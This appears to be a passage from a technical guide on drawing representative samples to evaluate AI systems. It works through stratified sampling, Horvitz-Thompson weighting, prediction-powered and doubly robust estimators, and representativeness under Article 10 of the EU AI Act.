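The team has to write down which cases the score should describe and over what period, for example all questions that customers sent to an assistant in October. It also has to choose what to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views, rather than of images, that go to rule-breaking content on Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Suppose 10 of a site's 1,000 images break a rule, and users see each of those 10 images 10 times and every other image 1,000 times. Then 1% of the images break the rule, but they receive only about 0.01% of the views.

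Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, advise developers to ask what a dataset should represent and for which groups. One of their examples is a hate-speech detector for Portuguese. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil, so a detector could do well on posts from Brazil and badly on posts from Portugal. A test set labelled only "Portuguese" would not show which group its score applies to.

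Next, the team needs a list of cases to sample from, called a sampling frame. For an assistant already in use, this is usually a log of requests. The log may lack conversations that users deleted or did not allow the company to study. Those requests have a selection probability of zero, so weighting cannot correct for their absence, but the team can estimate how many are missing. If the log misses 5% of requests and the assistant is right on 90% of the rest, its overall accuracy is between 85.5% and 90.5%.

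Teams can also create gaps in a validation set by the way they choose what to label. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) discuss researchers looking for social media posts about inflation. Such posts are rare, so researchers often label only posts that contain certain keywords. A language model's mistakes probably vary with the words in a post, so its results on the labelled posts may not show how it handles the others. Dell and Rambachan suggest giving every post some chance of selection, with a higher chance for posts closer to the topic.

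### Rare cases, weighted back

In a simple random sample, every case on the list has the same chance of selection. Precision depends on how many cases the team draws and hardly at all on population size. With 400 random requests, the 95% margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points, whether the log contains 100,000 requests or 100 million.

Bergman and colleagues point out that majority groups dominate the results of a simple random sample, so a failure that affects a minority can go unnoticed. The usual solution is a stratified sample, in which the team divides the list into groups and draws separately from each.

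Suppose a health assistant receives 100,000 requests in a month. Of these, 1,000 concern emergencies, where a wrong answer could be fatal. The team can mark only 1,000 answers. It samples 400 of the emergencies and 600 of the other requests, and gets these results.

| | Requests in the month | Requests drawn | Selection probability | Weight | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 280 (70%) |
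| Everything else | 99,000 | 600 | 0.00606 | 165 | 540 (90%) |

The assistant answered 820 of the 1,000 sampled requests correctly, or 82%. This understates its accuracy in use because emergencies make up 40% of the sample and 1% of the requests. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each result by its selection probability:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ yⱼ/πⱼ

Here N is the size of the population, yⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, πⱼ is the selection probability of case j, and the sum runs over the sampled cases. In the example, the estimate is (280 × 2.5 + 540 × 165) / 100,000 = 89.8%.

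The estimator is unbiased because case j is sampled with probability πⱼ and weighted by 1/πⱼ when it is, so on average it counts once. This is importance weighting, but the team chose the probabilities and doesn't have to estimate them.

Oversampling the emergencies widens the margin of error on the overall figure from about 1.9 points, for a simple random sample of 1,000, to about 2.4. But a simple random sample would contain only about ten emergencies, so the margin of error on the assistant's accuracy for them would be nearly 30 points. With 400 emergencies, it is about 3.5 points.

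The team must save the selection probabilities, because nobody could calculate the 89.8% from the 82% without them. Dell and Rambachan ask researchers who publish a dataset to publish its selection probabilities too. Benchmark makers often document much less. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared the public documentation of 635 benchmarks with a list of what it should contain, and found that the median benchmark covered 10.7% of the list.

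### Looking for failures without inflating them

Oversampling can also reduce the sample size needed to measure a rare failure. Pinterest selects items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's probability above zero, and new items without a score receive a typical one. Over a year of daily use, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

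The risk score affects which items Pinterest examines but does not count as evidence that an item breaks a rule. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

Relying too heavily on the score widens the interval. In a simulation with 10,000 sampled items, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, probably because the few violations with low scores then had huge weights.

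Even with a representative sample, grading errors can distort the measured rate. Suppose that 0.1% of views show a violation, and that the language model grading them catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. If the team knows both error rates, it can calculate the true rate, as with the hospital patients in the section on statistics. Dobi and colleagues estimate these error rates by having people check a random part of the same sample. Error rates measured on a separate set of convenient examples could be wrong for this sample.

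### Related items and the split

Cases often come in related groups, such as several requests from one user, sentences from one document or scans from one hospital. A random split can put cases from the same group in both the training and test sets, which probably inflated some of the scores on Quora Question Pairs.

Assigning whole families to one part prevents this. Which families matter depends on what the score should measure. A hospital buying a model built elsewhere needs results from hospitals that contributed no training data. A company whose assistant will keep serving the same customers can train on their earlier requests and test on later ones, because that is how it will use the model.

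Related items also provide less information than unrelated ones. Suppose a team draws 100 users and marks ten requests from each, and results for any two requests from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be with unrelated requests. The 1,000 requests are about as informative as 357 unrelated ones, and a margin of error that ignores this will be too narrow. Marking one request from each of 1,000 users would avoid most of the loss, if the team weights each result by the number of requests its user sent.

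### Adding cheap automatic grades

People's grades are expensive, while a language model can grade every answer in a log for very little. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It averages the automatic grades over the whole log, then corrects that average by the typical difference between human and automatic grades in a small random sample:

θ̂ = (average automatic grade on all N cases) + (average of human grade − automatic grade on the n sampled cases)

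Suppose an automatic grader passes 84% of 100,000 logged answers. In a random sample of 500, it passes 86%, while people pass 80%. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole log is 84 − 6 = 78%. This is lower than the 80% from the human grades alone because, judging by the automatic grades, the sample was slightly easier than the rest of the log.

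The estimate is also more precise if the human and automatic grades usually agree. If they differ on 10% of the answers, the margin is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 from the human grades alone, so adding the automatic grades narrows the margin as much as about 330 more human grades would. If they differ on 20%, the margin is about 3.9 points, so the automatic grades make the estimate less precise.

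A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving poor automatic grades less influence. Kawano and colleagues compared the two versions on 34 types of benchmark task, using an earlier model's answers as a weak predictor of whether a newer model would be right. The typical error was 8.2 points with no predictions, 10.6 with the basic method and 8.0 with a tuned version like PPI++.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a formula that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. It also shows that applying one correction to every group can bias comparisons between them. Suppose an automatic grader overscores model A by 2 points and model B by 6. If the team calculates one correction from all the human grades and applies it to both models, the comparison will still be biased by 4 points in B's favour. The team needs a separate correction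 for each model, because collecting more human grades would only make the shared correction more precise.

### When people grade a skewed sample

The guarantee behind prediction-powered inference holds only if the answers that people grade are selected at random. Kawano and colleagues broke this condition in a simulation using PRISM data by oversampling responses that users had rejected, and larger samples did not remove the resulting bias. The data contain 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people on a scale of 1 to 100. The ratings averaged 81.7 for responses that people chose to continue with and 54.1 for the others.

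The simulation sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of the others. It then estimated average satisfaction for each of 63 combinations of model and conversation type, treating the sample as random. The estimates were too low, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, as Meng's argument about large samples predicts.

A rough calculation from the selection rule implies that about 40% of all responses were chosen ones. The average rating across all responses would then be about 65, compared with about 61 in the skewed sample. With a sample of 5% of the ratings, a data defect correlation of only 0.029 produced this error.

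Automatic grades would have removed little of the bias. The language model that Kawano and colleagues used as a judge scored chosen and rejected responses only about 5 points apart, while people rated them about 28 points apart. The judge's scores therefore missed most of the difference that selection had distorted, and the correction term would have had the same bias.

### Doubly robust correction

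Sometimes a skewed sample of human grades is all that a team has. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a correction for this situation that uses two models. One predicts the human grade for any case, partly from automatic grades. The other estimates an importance weight for each graded case. The estimate is

θ̂ = (average predicted grade in the target population) + (weighted average of human grade − predicted grade in the skewed sample)

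This is prediction-powered inference with weights in the correction term. If the weights are right, the correction removes any error in the predictions. Bad weights do no harm as long as the predictions are right on average for each kind of case, because the correction is then zero.

Model A from the invented search benchmark is right on 95% of short queries and 60% of long ones. In use, 40% of queries are short, so its accuracy there is 74%. Suppose an analyst has marked answers from the benchmark but only unmarked queries from use.

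| Predicted accuracy (short, long) | Share of short queries assumed in the weights | Average prediction in use | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% (wrong) | 40% (right) | 78% | −4 | 74% |
| 95%, 60% (right) | 60% (wrong) | 74% | 0 | 74% |
| 90%, 70% (wrong) | 60% (wrong) | 78% | −1 | 77% |

In the last row, the predictions and the weights are both wrong, and so is the combined estimate, though it is closer to the true value than the estimate from the predictions alone (78%) or the weights alone (81%). In this example the analyst could count the short queries, but real weights are much harder to estimate because they have to account for many features of a text at once.

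Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on one synthetic dataset and two based on real conversations, while varying how skewed the human ratings were. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average. RePPI is another extension of prediction-powered inference.

| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
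| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The improvement is large, but on DICES, the only one of the three with ratings from people, the intervals still missed the true value about three times as often as they should. (GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM.)

The method also assumes that the recorded characteristics of raters and conversations explain every difference between the sample and the target population that affects the ratings. If some raters skip distressing conversations, and would have judged them more harshly than raters of the same age, sex and education who stay, neither model can learn this because those ratings are missing. Guerdan and colleagues created much of the skew from characteristics they had recorded, so their results are weak evidence about skew from other causes. The method also cannot correct for the absence of cases that had no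 chance of selection. A doubly robust estimate is useful when a random sample is impossible, but even a small random sample is easier to defend.

### Results by group, and new samples

The health assistant's overall accuracy of 89.8% does not show that its accuracy on emergencies is 70%, so the team should report each group's result with its own interval. These intervals become wide when there are many groups. Kawano and colleagues had about 27 marked questions for each of their 34 types of task, and the typical error of a group's score was 8.2 points.

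They reduced this by combining each group's score with a prediction based on the other groups. The weight on the group's own score is

σ² / (σ² + d)

where σ² is how much the groups' true accuracies vary around their predictions and d is the sampling variance of the group's score. If the true accuracies typically differ from the predictions by 5 points and the score has a standard error of 8, its weight is 25/(25 + 64) ≈ 0.28. With a good measure of each question's difficulty, the most elaborate version of this method cut the typical error to 5.9 points.

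Smoothing a group's score with data from other groups makes unusually poor performance look closer to average than it is. For a group such as emergencies, it is safer to mark more answers than to borrow from other groups. A report that uses smoothed scores should print the unsmoothed ones beside them.

A sample describes only the period it was drawn from, so the team must draw new ones as use changes. Pinterest draws a sample every day. With 10,000 to 100,000 graded items a day, depending on the policy, it can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a violation rate from one week to the next. A change of that size may come from the grader. Dobi and colleagues found that for many policies, grading problems and shifts in topic caused more of the daily variation than sampling error did. When the rate jumps, they grade the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before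 accepting the jump as real.

### Private traffic, cost and future uses

Outside researchers can't draw a random sample from a company's private traffic. The company can, and it can publish its method and results, as OpenAI did with its deployment simulations. Readers then have to trust the company, and companies sometimes publish only some of their results. Pinterest, for example, keeps its absolute violation rates confidential. It would be better for an independent auditor to draw the sample inside the company, because the conversations could stay private and the person choosing which ones to grade would have no stake in the result.

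Privacy also limits the sample. Bergman and colleagues note that some communities may not want to appear in a dataset. A team that respects that wish will have a less complete list, and should report how many people it left out.

When a random sample isn't possible, Dell and Rambachan recommend stating the assumptions that replace it. A researcher can sometimes report a range of possible answers and calculate how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Agreement among several AI graders is not an adequate substitute, because leading models tend to make the same mistakes.

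A representative validation set can cost less than one might expect. In the earlier example based on Meng's formula, 10,000 skewed queries were about as informative as 40 random ones, so marking 400 random queries gives a team about ten times as much information for a twenty-fifth of the work. For yes-or-no labels, Dell and Rambachan find that a couple of hundred careful human grades are often enough when the automatic grades are reasonably accurate. Kawano and colleagues spent about six dollars on automatic grades for all 68,371 PRISM responses.

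Measuring small differences between models takes many requests. If two models answer the same 400 requests and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the requests, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 3 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 3,800 requests. A buyer may reasonably decide that a difference too small to detect with 400 requests is too small to matter.

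The objection about future uses has no statistical answer, because a random sample of October's requests contains nothing about a feature that launches in November. If the assistant answers 90% of current requests correctly, and an untested use grows to 10% of the total, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. Experts can write test questions for the new feature in advance. These may reveal serious faults but can't show how often users will meet them. A limited release to randomly chosen users would provide the first fair sample.

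### Systems with many uses

Some critics argue that a general-purpose system has no single target population, so no dataset can be representative. Raji, Bender and colleagues similarly argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE should not be treated as measures of general ability, because any dataset covers particular tasks in particular contexts.

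They are right that sampling cannot justify a claim about ability in general. A model's accuracy depends on the mix of requests, as it did for the invented search models, so an average over all the developer's customers may not match the accuracy that either a software company or a law firm would get.

But each company that uses a general model has a definite target population, the requests it sends, and can sample from it. A developer can also sample all the requests its service received in a month, as long as it describes the result as accuracy on that month's traffic. Bergman and colleagues add that developers who avoid choosing a domain to keep a system general still make an undisclosed choice, because the system will be better at some tasks than others. Developers of general models can help buyers most by publishing separate results for each type of request, which buyers can weight by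 their own mix of requests.

### When an unrepresentative test is better

A representative sample is useful for estimating how often something happens, but less suited to finding out what can go wrong. Bergman and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the Portuguese spoken in Portugal has ten times as many distinct hateful phrases as the Portuguese spoken in Brazil. A developer looking for gaps in a hate speech detector would then need many more examples from Portugal, even though Brazil has far more speakers. Giving extra weight to a few posts from Portugal could not replace those examples, because it would only count the same phrases more often.

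A validation set used to compare groups needs enough examples from each group. Bergman and colleagues describe *Gender Shades*, an audit that used photographs of parliamentarians from several countries to compare how well commercial software analysed the faces of darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. A random sample of the software's ordinary use might have contained too few darker-skinned women to reveal the problem. A later audit found that the gaps between groups had narrowed in the products of the companies *Gender Shades* had named.

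Adversarial tests also do not need a representative sample, because an attacker searches for a request that works. A single successful attack proves that the system can fail, however the tester found it.

These tests measure how often users will meet a failure only if the team drew the cases with known probabilities. When the team can do this, as with the health assistant's emergencies, the same sample can both reveal failures and estimate how often users will meet them. Hand-written attacks have no selection probabilities, so their results belong in a separate part of the report, not in an average with the rest.

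### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk systems built by training models on data to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must meet these standards for the system's intended purpose, and developers must take account of the place and setting in which people will use it. They must also look for likely biases and gaps in the data.

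Because the Act ties representativeness to a system's intended purpose, it avoids much of the difficulty with general-purpose systems. A developer of software for screening job applicants in Spain needs data that represent those applicants, not everything a language model might read. But the Act does not prescribe a sampling method or define "sufficiently" representative. A developer with a stratified sample and a record of its selection probabilities would have a much stronger case than one with a large convenience sample.

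These duties were due to apply to many systems in August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

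According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. These documents are supposed to turn the legal wording into concrete procedures, so they may settle what counts as sufficiently representative in practice.

The amendment also makes it easier to check results by group. A developer can't compare a system's accuracy across ethnic groups, for example, without knowing each person's ethnicity, and EU law restricts the use of such information. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the amended Act gives developers more room to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.
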